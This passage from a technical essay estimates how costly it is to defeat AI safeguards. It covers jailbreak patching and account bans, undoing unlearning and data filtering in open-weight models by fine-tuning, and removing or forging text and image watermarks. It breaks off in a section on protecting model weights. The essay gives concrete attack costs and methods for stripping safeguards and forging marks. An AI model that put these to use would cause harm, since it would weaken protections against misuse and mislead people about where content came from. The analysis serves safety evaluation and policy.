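| Developer's response to BPJ | Cost of the project |
|---|---|
| No bans or patches | $330 |
| Patches within a day | $9,900 |
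| Bans after 100 flags | $33,000 |
| Both | about $1 million |

Neither response reaches $450,000 alone, but together they do because their effects multiply. If accounts cost $1 each, the total would be only about $110,000. The total also assumes that every search starts from scratch. An attacker who could adapt the old text to the patched classifier might need far fewer queries.

OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the jailbreaks the institute reported for GPT-5.6 before launch, according to Penligent, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check they no longer worked. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed measures specifically against BPJ. They had at least six weeks to start before the institute published the method, a warning that a criminal using it wouldn't have given them.

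In biology, a developer that reliably blocks jailbreaks within a day could therefore rely on patching for about five doublings, or a factor of about 30. That would more than cover the jump allowance of 8 (three doublings), but only half of BPJ's ten-doubling drop. Each new jailbreak would still need to be expensive, since many people can afford 30 times a few hundred dollars.

Patching helps much less against cyberattacks. The jailbreaks the institute found for GPT-5.6 kept working through long tasks in which the model finds and exploits software flaws on its own. If an attacker can finish such a task in a few hours, a patch the next day comes too late. Either jailbreaking the model has to be hard enough before the first attempt, or the developer has to keep the most dangerous abilities from the general public. OpenAI partly does the latter by reserving GPT-5.6's most sensitive cyber and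 biology capabilities for defenders it trusts.

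## Unlearning and fine-tuning resistance in open-weight models

In the earlier example, account bans and daily patches raised the cost of a project using BPJ from $330 to about $1 million. A developer who publishes a model's weights can use neither defense. Attackers can then run as many attacks as they like on their own machines, without the developer's monitoring or filters.

People who download an open-weight model keep their copies, so its developer cannot withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and conclude that enough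 fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make doing so burdensome. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

The attack cost here is whatever it takes to restore an ability that the developer removed or blocked, measured in training steps, examples, tokens or dollars. In each step the attacker shows the model a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly. The computation for the whole attack is roughly

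operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, assume that an H100 GPU costs $4 an hour and runs at about a third of its top speed. At that price, training a model with seven billion parameters on a million tokens costs about 14 cents.

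### Scrambling what the model knows

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), published in 2024, is the unlearning method that researchers most often use for comparison. It works on a finished model. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into lists of numbers, called representations, which later layers use. RMU retrains the model so that dangerous text produces useless representations while other text produces the same ones as before. It does this by minimising

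‖*h*(dangerous text) − *c* × *u*‖² + *α* × ‖*h*(harmless text) − *h*₀(harmless text)‖²

Here *h* is the representation in the retrained model and *h*₀ the one in the original. The first term pulls the representation of dangerous text towards a random direction *u*, scaled by *c*. The second penalises any change in the representation of harmless text, with weight *α*.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a Llama model with eight billion parameters on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons. After unlearning with RMU, the model scored 26%, about what guessing would give, so it seemed to have forgotten the subject. The team then fine-tuned it at five learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. At four of the five, the score passed 60% within 23 to 40 steps. At the slowest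 rate, it reached only 56% after 510 steps, so a tester who tried only that rate would have greatly overestimated RMU's resistance to fine-tuning.

Such a quick recovery suggests that unlearning did not remove the knowledge. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this by retraining unlearned models on some of the missing facts and asking about others. The models also regained most of the other facts, which the retraining could not have taught them. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from Jakub Łucki and colleagues, who found unlearning no more robust than ordinary refusal training because both mainly hide knowledge. Newer methods do somewhat better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes an addition to an existing method and finds that, when models have forgotten equally well, the addition reduces relearning but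 does not prevent it.

### Training against simulated attacks

Nothing in RMU's formula concerns what happens when somebody retrains the model. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) adds this. In each round, the training program simulates several steps of a fine-tuning attack on the current model and measures how harmful the result is. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have achieved less. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write the objective in a form that comes down to minimising

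average over attacks of harm(attack(*θ*)) + *λ* × loss on harmless text

where *θ* stands for the weights and *λ* sets how much ordinary usefulness counts. They also found that some models protected in this way give harmful answers under attacks that involve no training at all.

Papers that propose such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *TamperBench* that outside testers have found resistance to several hundred at best. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who were among the first to check, found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, TAR held out for 66 to 126 steps and RMU for 23 to 40 at the same four learning rates. The quickest attack on TAR took 1.5 doublings more steps than the quickest attack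 on RMU.

In *TamperBench*, the broadest test so far, Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials of different settings for each pairing of attack and model, and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score for one Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76, but it cut that model's general knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

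The team also applied seven defences to three models each and tuned two of the defences against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. One of these, Booster, then cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, neither of the two defences, tuned or not, kept any model's score below 0.82. Defences like these might protect a company that fine-tunes a model carelessly, but they do little against someone trying to remove the safeguard. Larger models were no safer. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached a harmfulness score of 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples.

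*TamperBench* measures refusals, so its attackers only had to unlock knowledge that the models still had.

### Slowing training down

A developer could also leave the knowledge in place and make all further training slow. Training moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error, and on a steep surface it has to take smaller steps to avoid overshooting. For the best standard method that uses only slopes, the number of steps grows roughly as

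steps ≈ √(2 × *L* × *d*² / *ε*)

where *L* measures how sharply the surface curves, *d* is the distance the weights have to move, and *ε* is the error that the attacker will accept. Making *L* four times as large doubles the number of steps.

Rosati and colleagues wrote a program, SpecDef, that raises *L* as far as the developer likes without changing the model's answers. Applying it to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds. On the growth test, SpecDef looks almost as good as adding bits to a cryptographic key, because the defender's work hardly changes while the attacker's can grow without limit.

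However, the same paper proves that an attacker who understands the defence can restore normal training speed by making the model somewhat larger, with overhead proportional to its size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, including SpecDef. Turning the setting up further therefore does not help against an informed attacker, though it may still prevent accidental damage.

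### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. They built a list of suspicious terms and flagged every training document that contained two or more. Their stronger filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the total. A weaker filter used a classifier to restore harmless flagged documents from the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. On unrelated subjects, the models trained on filtered data did as well as the one trained on unfiltered data.

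O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers. They report substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times that of the best methods that modify a finished model. Maiwald and colleagues treat the same 10,000 steps as enough for full recovery and estimate that one such run costs about $50. Because O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 10,000 steps, $50 is better read as a lower bound on the cost of full recovery, but at that rate another 3,000 steps would add only $15.

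O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a lot either. They point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They expect the training data to be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP tests and documents, which are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, cost over $200,000 to produce, and an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a suitable collection. But if one attacker posts the data or the retrained model online, others can use it without paying.

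In some fields the data are already public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids as chatbots learn from text, and left out all viral proteins and their close relatives. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with three billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on one GPU and cost $47 to $79. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes a case in which filtering protected even less. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, yet the model's internal representations were good enough to predict the effects of viral mutations without any fine-tuning.

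### Whether missing knowledge explains the resistance

The filtered Deep Ignorance models might be slow to retrain because they lack the knowledge, or because the form of their weights makes them learn slowly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argued for the second explanation in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026). They rewrote a filtered model's weights in a mathematically equivalent form, which left its answers unchanged but made it learn faster. They then ran a short attack of 293 steps.

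| Model | Accuracy on the questions used in training | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, weights rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% |

They conclude that the reported resistance is just an artefact of how the weights are written. The first column, which covers the training questions, supports this, but a model can do well on those questions by memorising them. On new questions, rewriting the weights closed only about 60% of the gap. The remaining six points could be chance, since each result averages only three runs. An attack this short is also weak evidence of what happens over 10,000 steps.

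There is also a theoretical argument that showing knowledge is absent doesn't prove it would be slow to return. It rests on a constructed model whose representations contain no information about the answers but which learns them in a single training step. Testers have to measure directly how quickly the knowledge returns, and they should try tricks that take little compute, like rewriting the weights, before they report a figure.

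### Finer filters and active suppression

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation.

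That is nearly 13 doublings, but it measures how much the model failed to learn rather than how hard it is to teach afterwards. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered model on medical papers, it needed 13 times as many tokens to match an unfiltered model as an RMU-treated model did, or 3.7 doublings. Filtering whole documents gained only about half a doubling over RMU.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the program takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. In the largest model, with about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's predictions of medical text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The gain grew with model size, from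 a factor of three in the smallest model to a factor of 20, or 4.3 doublings, in the largest.

The absolute amounts are tiny, though. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.01% of the tokens in the model's original training, and processing them costs about four cents at Maiwald and colleagues' prices. Performance on medical exam questions took longer to recover than performance on medical text. Even after eight times as much fine-tuning, the suppressed model did worse on the questions than the model with filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi haven't tested hazardous subjects or larger models, so it is too early to say whether the gain keeps growing.

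### Teaching the subject again

Trying every key sets an upper limit on a cipher's strength, which the designer can raise by lengthening the key. Removed knowledge has an upper limit too, because an attacker can always teach the subject again from whatever data they can get. This costs

limit = price of the data + 6 × *N* × *D* × price of one operation

A better safeguard doesn't raise this limit, because an attacker who finds one model unusually hard to teach can start from another open-weight model of similar ability. In *DETER*, for example, an attacker with both billion-parameter models would choose the one that is merely ignorant of medicine over the one that takes 20 times as much training. RMU and TAR fall far below the limit because they leave knowledge in the model that an attacker can recover. Filtering can come close, but only if the filter misses very little.

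The limit also falls over time. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, the computing part of the cost drops to a tenth in five years. If better training methods also halve the amount of computing needed every 18 months, it drops to a hundredth, so an attack that takes $50 of computing today would take 50 cents' worth. Data may also get cheaper if AI models become good at collecting or writing it, although nobody has measured how fast.

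In the earlier calculation, an attack on an open-weight safeguard meant to last five years had to cost at least $2.4 million, or $90 billion if attacks get cheaper as fast as AI does. The table uses the lower target. It includes only computing costs, on the assumption that each step against RMU or TAR costs half a cent, the same as a step against the Deep Ignorance models.

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning | Price | Doublings short of $30,000 | Doublings short of $2.4 million |
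|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, 8 billion parameters | 23 steps | 12 cents | 18 | 24 |
| TAR, 8 billion parameters | 66 steps | 33 cents | 16 | 23 |
| Deep Ignorance filtering, 6.9 billion parameters | 10,000 steps or more | $50 or more | 9 or fewer | 16 or fewer |
| Protein filtering, 3 billion parameters | 12 to 20 GPU-hours | $47 to $79 | 9 | 15 |

Breaking any of these safeguards already costs well under the $30,000 a novice might spend, so none has any margin. If an attacker on the Deep Ignorance models also had to spend $200,000 on data, the cost would be nearly three doublings above $30,000 but still 3.6 doublings short of the five-year target.

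Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost of recovery by retraining rose with model size and think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But much of the increase came from the extra computation a larger model needs for each token. The number of tokens needed may not have risen at all between their 650-million-parameter and three-billion-parameter models. If a trillion-parameter model could relearn the subject from the same 305 million tokens as the Deep Ignorance models, the computing would cost about $7,000, still two doublings short of $30,000.

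### What filtering is still good for

Filtering is worth doing even without a margin, because it requires so little of the developer. Someone who wants the missing knowledge has to find the data and know how to fine-tune a model, and many novices can do neither. Filtering also keeps working after ordinary fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, the filtered ones regained no dangerous knowledge, while circuit breaking, a method that scrambles representations somewhat like RMU, quickly stopped working.

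The protein results are also somewhat encouraging. Filtering only some virus families out of the training data made the model worse mostly at those families. Fine-tuning works best with data on the specific viruses the attacker cares about, so controlling access to newly collected data could keep attacks difficult. This won't help where the data are already public.

Filtering training data works only for some kinds of ability. Casper and colleagues report that it has done best on whole fields of science and has not produced lasting protection against toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They also mention that one attempt, for gpt-oss, was ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

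A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the abstract of a relevant paper with each question, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. An attacker who can easily find such texts could read them without the model, so this weakness matters most when the model can do more with a text than the attacker can.

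### Limiting what the model could ever do

A developer can instead assume that attackers will remove every safeguard, and release the model only if the result would be tolerable. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes such a test of gpt-oss. The company fine-tuned the model on biological tasks with web browsing and on hacking exercises, to make it as capable as possible at both. The retrained model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the level the company classes as "High" for biological risk. Any margin is the gap between the retrained model's capability and the dangerous level, so it doesn't depend on the safeguards.

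Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, used a similar argument for its open-weight model Inkling in 2026. After its own fine-tuning study and tests by four outside organisations, it concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls the removal of dangerous capabilities an active research question. For riskier models, the company suggests a staged release, which could include monitored access, fine-tuning on the developer's servers and early access for vetted defenders. It would widen access only when the evidence supports it.

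Developers who rely on a model's limited capability also need a margin, because a test in 2025 shows only what people could get out of the model with the data, tools and training methods of 2025, and they may get more out of the same weights in 2030. Comparing each new model with those already available also lets the accepted risk gradually rise, since every release becomes part of the next comparison. To allow for this, a developer could require the model to remain well below the dangerous level of capability even after retraining. If a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, no safeguard measured so far would protect it for five years after release, so the developer's remaining option is to keep the weights private and guard them against theft.

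## Watermarks against removal and forgery

A watermark lets people check afterwards where text or an image came from, but it doesn't stop a model from producing anything. Like an open-weight model, watermarked text and images stay exposed to attack because the developer can't recall the copies, even if the model that made them never leaves the developer's servers. Once somebody has posted a marked picture, anyone can save it and spend as long as they like trying to remove or forge the mark.

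### Counting marked words

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known watermark for text in 2023. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes how it works, one token at a time:

1. A function of a secret key and the preceding tokens marks part of the vocabulary. The selection changes at every step and looks random to anyone without the key.
2. The program adds a bonus *δ* to the model's score for each marked token, which multiplies that token's chances relative to unmarked ones by e^*δ*. The model then picks its next token as usual.
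3. A detector that has the key works out the selection at each step and counts how many tokens in the text belong to it.

Text from other sources contains marked tokens only about as often as chance predicts. The detector therefore calculates a score, which *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) calls standard:

*z* = (marked − *gT*) / √(*T* × *g* × (1 − *g*))

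Here *T* is the number of tokens and *g* is the share expected by chance, so *z* is how many standard deviations the count is above its chance level.

Suppose the key marks half the vocabulary at each step, and 280 of a text's 400 tokens (70%) are marked. Text without the watermark would have 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so this text is 8 standard deviations above the average (*z* = 8). If someone rewrites the text and the marked share drops to 56%, *z* falls to 2.4. About one in 120 human-written texts would score that high by chance, far too many to justify an accusation of cheating. With a threshold of 4, the detector should wrongly flag about one human-written text in 30,000. A text with 56% of its tokens marked would need to be about 1,110 tokens long to reach that threshold.

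These false-alarm rates are approximate. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that detectors based on *z* raise more false alarms than the calculation predicts, and gives an exact test for schemes that mark each word independently.

### Longer texts and stronger marks

A longer text or a bigger bonus can help a watermark survive more rewriting. The table shows how many tokens are needed to keep *z* at 4. The surplus is the marked share minus 50%.

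| Part of the surplus that survives rewriting | Tokens needed if 70% were marked | Tokens needed if 80% were marked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 44 |
| Half | 400 | 178 |
| 30% | 1,110 | 494 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 4,440 |

Each time the surviving surplus halves, the text has to be four times as long to be detected as reliably. If one round of automatic rewriting removes half the surplus, an attacker can run another round with little effort, but the developer can't make a user's email four times as long to compensate.

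The developer sets the size of the bonus. If marked words would normally have half the probability, raising their share to 70% requires making them 2.3 times as likely relative to the others, and 80% requires four times. A larger bonus makes the model choose a less likely word more often. According to *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), a high bonus makes the mark more robust but the text worse. The gain is also limited, because even a text made up entirely of marked words would need 178 tokens to stay detectable after losing 70% of its surplus.

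The developer could also lower the threshold, which would catch more rewritten text but accuse more innocent people. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 would cut false alarms about a hundredfold but require 56% more text to detect the watermark.

Claude and Gemini use a method that avoids damaging the text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude's mark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When several words would fit, the model normally picks one using a random number. SynthID-Text instead derives that number from the key and the last few words, but the choice still looks random. Google DeepMind gave some Gemini users marked answers and found no significant difference in their ratings.

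This kind of mark still needs places where the model could use any of several words. There are few of these in code, in factual passages or in a person's text that Claude has only proofread. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives an example paragraph in which eight of the 55 words could easily have been different. At that rate, a 400-word text has about 58 such places.

### What a secret key can protect

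Removing a watermark causes false negatives, where the detector misses content the model made, while forging one causes false positives, where the detector attributes content to a model that didn't make it. *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026) describes forgery as more damaging when people use watermarks to prove where an image came from, and notes that a watermark's resistance to removal is not evidence that it resists forgery.

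To write a marked text from scratch, a forger has to know which words the key favours. If a standard cryptographic function selects those words, the developer can choose the key length as for a cipher. But a bonus like Kirchenbauer's changes how often words appear, so someone who collects enough marked text might learn part of the pattern without finding the key. In 2023 Christ, Gunn and Zamir designed a watermark that avoids this. Without the key, no feasible computation can distinguish its output from the model's ordinary output.

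An attacker can also forge text more simply, by asking the model for a harmless text and then editing it, and no key length prevents this. In the example with 400 tokens and a *z* of 8, a forger could replace half the text with their own words before *z* fell to 4, since about half of those words would be marked by chance. Changing "did" to "did not" would barely affect the score. Making the watermark harder to remove also lets this forger change more of the text before the watermark becomes undetectable.

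A digital signature has the opposite weakness. When Claude produces an image file, it attaches a signed note about the file's origin. Nobody can forge that note without breaking the signature scheme or stealing the key, but a screenshot of the image won't include it.

### Codes that look like noise

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, tried to make a watermark that is both undetectable and survives some editing. Their codes produce strings of bits that look random but contain a hidden pattern. In an image generator, the bits set the sign of each random number the process starts from. Stable Diffusion 2.1 starts from 16,384 of them.

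The secret key is a list of checks, each a set of *t* positions in the string. The program chooses bits that add up to an even number at each check's positions, then flips some bits to hide the pattern and adds a fixed mask. The detector removes the mask and counts how many checks still have an even sum. About half do in a random string, and more do in a marked one.

A larger *t* makes checks harder for an attacker to find, but it also gives each check more positions where an error can spoil it. At the 7.4% bit error rate that one team measured in images, about 81% of checks hold when *t* is 3, 66% when it is 7 and 55% when it is 14.

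The security of these codes rests on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be hard, mainly learning parity with noise, which means finding a hidden rule about odd and even sums when some of the data are wrong. The same team, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, calculated what it would take to break the only practical version at realistic sizes. They found three attacks:

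- One recovers part of the secret key. Against the image scheme it needs fewer than 2^46 operations at every setting.
- Another exploits a flaw in how the program generates keys. With *t* at 3, every key in the tests was weak in this way. At some settings the attacker can detect a mark with about 2^22 operations, a fraction of a second's work for a laptop.
- The third works out which bits the program flipped, then adds errors in just the places where they do most harm. This removes the mark. Against the text scheme it takes at most 2^75 operations, whatever the settings.

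By Lenstra's formula, adequate protection in 2026 requires 86 bits, so the text scheme is at least 11 bits short and the image scheme at least 40. In a test on 100 images with *t* set to 3, the third attack removed 67% of the watermarks with very small changes to the pixels and 96% with changes twice as large.

Better settings stop the first attack, and a new way of generating keys makes weak keys much rarer. The third attack is harder to prevent. Wang and colleagues calculate that 128-bit security would require a code of more than 2^24 bits. Even on their generous assumption that each token can carry 32 bits, the text would need over 524,000 tokens, as many as several novels. Designers can lengthen a cipher's key without making its messages longer, but they can't do the same with a code that has to fit inside the text.

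All three attacks use a public key that lets anyone add the mark. A developer that marks only its own output could keep that key private, and the attacks might then take more work. Even without an attack, the scheme had trouble with text. At normal settings, the tested model's output wasn't random enough to carry the code, and the developer's own detector couldn't find the mark. At more random settings, the detector found it in 60% of texts, but the model had begun mixing languages.

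### Why a key can't prevent removal

In Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, a "strong" watermark is one that nobody with limited computing power can remove without making the content much worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two things:

- a way to judge whether a changed answer is still as good as the original
- a way to make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality, and that can eventually lead from any good answer to almost any other.

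The attacker makes a small change to the watermarked answer, keeps the change if the answer is no worse, and repeats. After enough changes, the result is close to a random choice among all the good answers to the original request. A detector with few false alarms can flag only a small share of those answers, since otherwise it would flag many that people wrote themselves. The attacker's final version is therefore probably unmarked. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

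Longer keys don't make a watermark harder to remove, because the number of changes an attacker needs depends on the content. Suppose each change replaces a randomly chosen passage of five tokens. Replacing every passage in a text of 400 tokens takes about 400 successful changes, and a text twice as long takes about 900. The number of changes grows only slightly faster than the length of the text.

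Zhang and colleagues tested this on three text watermarks, using much weaker models than the theory allows.

| Watermark | Average *z* before | Average *z* after |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | 3.5 | 0.7 |

GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 (strong preference for the original) to +1 (strong preference for the altered version). The averages were between −0.07 and −0.09, so the attack did little damage.

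The main reply is that the two assumptions are harder to satisfy in practice. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) reports that texts moved away from their starting point slowly, and that the automatic judges of quality were wrong about 20% of edits. One editing method took 213 seconds per step, so a hundred steps would take about six hours and cost $24 at the $4 per GPU-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assumed. That is a real obstacle for someone with 10,000 articles, though only a nuisance for a student with one essay. But the obstacle is temporary, because computing gets cheaper and models get better at judging text. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improved.

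The theorem also guarantees the attacker only an equally good answer, which may not mean the same thing. That is enough for a student who needs a certain grade. A propagandist who needs particular claims in a particular order has fewer acceptable versions to choose from, though this also leaves fewer ways to embed the watermark.

For most text, an even easier attack is to ask an open-weight model that adds no watermark to rewrite the marked text. Rewriting 400 tokens with an eight-billion-parameter model costs well under a cent in computation. No watermark can make removal harder than getting an equally good text elsewhere, just as no unlearning method can make obtaining dangerous knowledge harder than teaching it to another model. The developer therefore can't build a margin against removal into ordinary prose. Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weaker watermarks, such as keeping AI-written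 text out of training data and making cheating less convenient.

### Attacks on image watermarks

Image watermarks have better prospects than text watermarks, because an attacker who wants to keep one particular picture has less freedom than someone rewriting an essay. Some theorems give image watermarks a limited guarantee. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) starts from the fact that an undetectable mark can still be easy to remove. With a pseudorandom code, an attacker who has a marked image can estimate the pattern of positive and negative numbers behind it and push the image away from that pattern. An earlier defence hid the pattern with the same secret transformation for every image. Lee and Chang show that an attacker who can send a batch of queries to the detector can recover the transformation and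 then remove the mark from any image.

Their own scheme uses a new transformation for each image. They prove that an attacker who adds a limited amount of noise, however they choose it, can do essentially no better than someone who adds random noise √2 times as large. This guarantee rests on cryptographic assumptions, so here a longer key does give some protection against removal. The theorem doesn't help if random noise that viewers would accept is enough to destroy the mark. It also assumes that the attacker chooses all queries before seeing any of the detector's answers.

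The systems in use don't have such proofs. SynthID-Image, Google DeepMind's watermark for pictures, uses one neural network to add the mark and another to detect it. *SynthID-Image* (2025) lists what makes an attacker dangerous, including stolen keys, copies of the same picture with and without the mark, computing power and many queries to the detector. *MarkNull* (2026) tested several removal attacks on 20 marked pictures. The mark withstood one but failed badly against the more advanced ones. Twenty pictures are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and the test doesn't give an attack cost in dollars.

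Google's users now depend more on this invisible mark. *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that they could switch off the visible mark while the invisible one remained.

Forging image marks has also become easier. The attack in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) needs only one marked image and no access to the detector, and can either remove the mark or copy it to another image. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) shows that adding a new watermark to a marked image often erases the old one. The attacker needs no special skill, only an ordinary watermarking program, and the image is left with a valid mark that points to the wrong source.

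*Reject and Report* (2026) describes a scheme meant to detect forgeries and raise an alarm. At first, forgers who knew the design but not its secrets could avoid the alarm with up to 95.2% of their images by making them look merely unverified. An added check cut this to at most 2.4% under most of the attacks and 13.6% under one. These rates come from a fixed set of attacks that the designers chose, so they deserve the same caution as the near-zero rates for jailbreak defences that Nasr and colleagues later overturned.

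### What the EU rules ask

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it. The marks must be as robust as is technically feasible. A voluntary code sets out the details, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Providers who don't sign must show by other means that their marks are adequate.

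The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) generally requires images, audio and video to carry both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. This makes sense because metadata is hard to forge but easy to strip, while a watermark stays with the content. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and providers must apply one to any text longer than 200 tokens.

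Marks have to survive ordinary processing, including compression, cropping, paraphrasing, repeated translation and printing followed by scanning. Providers must also assess how well the marks resist deliberate removal, copying and alteration. But the Code's robustness measure sets no minimum for the resources an attack must require and no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers can use their own tests.

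A strict number would be difficult to meet. For example, a short text of 200 tokens with a share of 70% has a *z* of 5.7, but if paraphrasing cuts the share to 56%, *z* falls to 1.7, below the threshold of 4. The Code accepts that marks in plain text may be less reliable and lets providers restrict the text detector to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers.

The Code otherwise requires a detector that everyone can use for content that reaches the public. This helps people check what they see, but it also lets attackers test their attacks. The Code suggests limiting queries, though Lee and Chang note that an attacker can spread a batch of them over many accounts. Programmers have already published an imitation of the SynthID detector that requires no account.

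Within days of Anthropic announcing its text watermark, removal tools appeared, one of them with more than 4,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026) reports that many of them only strip metadata or hidden characters, which doesn't affect a mark in the choice of words. The tools' makers couldn't check their claims without Anthropic's detector, which the company currently restricts to eligible organisations. Some users may not need a tool to avoid the watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older models may not mark text reliably if the user changes certain settings.

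### Marks that stay in circulation for years

A developer can give new content a better watermark at any time, but already published content keeps the old one. Someone who saves a marked picture in 2026 can attack it in 2036 with the tools available then. The watermark therefore has to hold up for as long as anyone might want to check the picture, which could be decades for court evidence or a historical archive.

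It is easy to plan for better attacks on the key. By Lenstra's formula, a key that has to hold until 2046 needs about 99 bits, so a 128-bit key leaves a margin of 29 doublings of the attacker's work. Theft of the key would be worse than a slow improvement in attacks, because the thief could forge marks on new content and make it look old. People could then disown genuine marked pictures by calling them forgeries.

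The developer can't deal with this by switching off the old detector, because the Code requires any replacement to recognise content marked earlier. As a partial remedy, the Code lets anyone who checks a file ask for a signed result that identifies the exact file and gives the date. If a forgery tool appears in 2030, a result from 2026 would still prove that the mark was already there. An archive or newspaper that expects to need such proof should have its files checked while the watermark is still hard to forge.

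## Protecting model weights from theft and extraction

Even if a developer never releases a model's weights, an attacker can try to break in and copy them, calculate them from the model's answers, or train another model on those answers until it has similar abilities.

Encryption gives a wide margin against the theft of stored weights. Someone who steals an encrypted file without the key has to break the cipher, and by Lenstra's standard even AES-128 has nearly 43 doublings to spare. But a server has to decrypt the weights to answer users, and an attacker who controls the server can copy them at that point, however long the key is. Confidential-computing processors reduce this exposure by decrypting data only inside the chip, but a longer key can't make up for a flaw in the chip's design. *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers'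 laptops.

### Five levels of security

Specialists therefore grade the protection of weights by the attackers it should stop. The research organisation RAND (2024) proposed five levels.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations |
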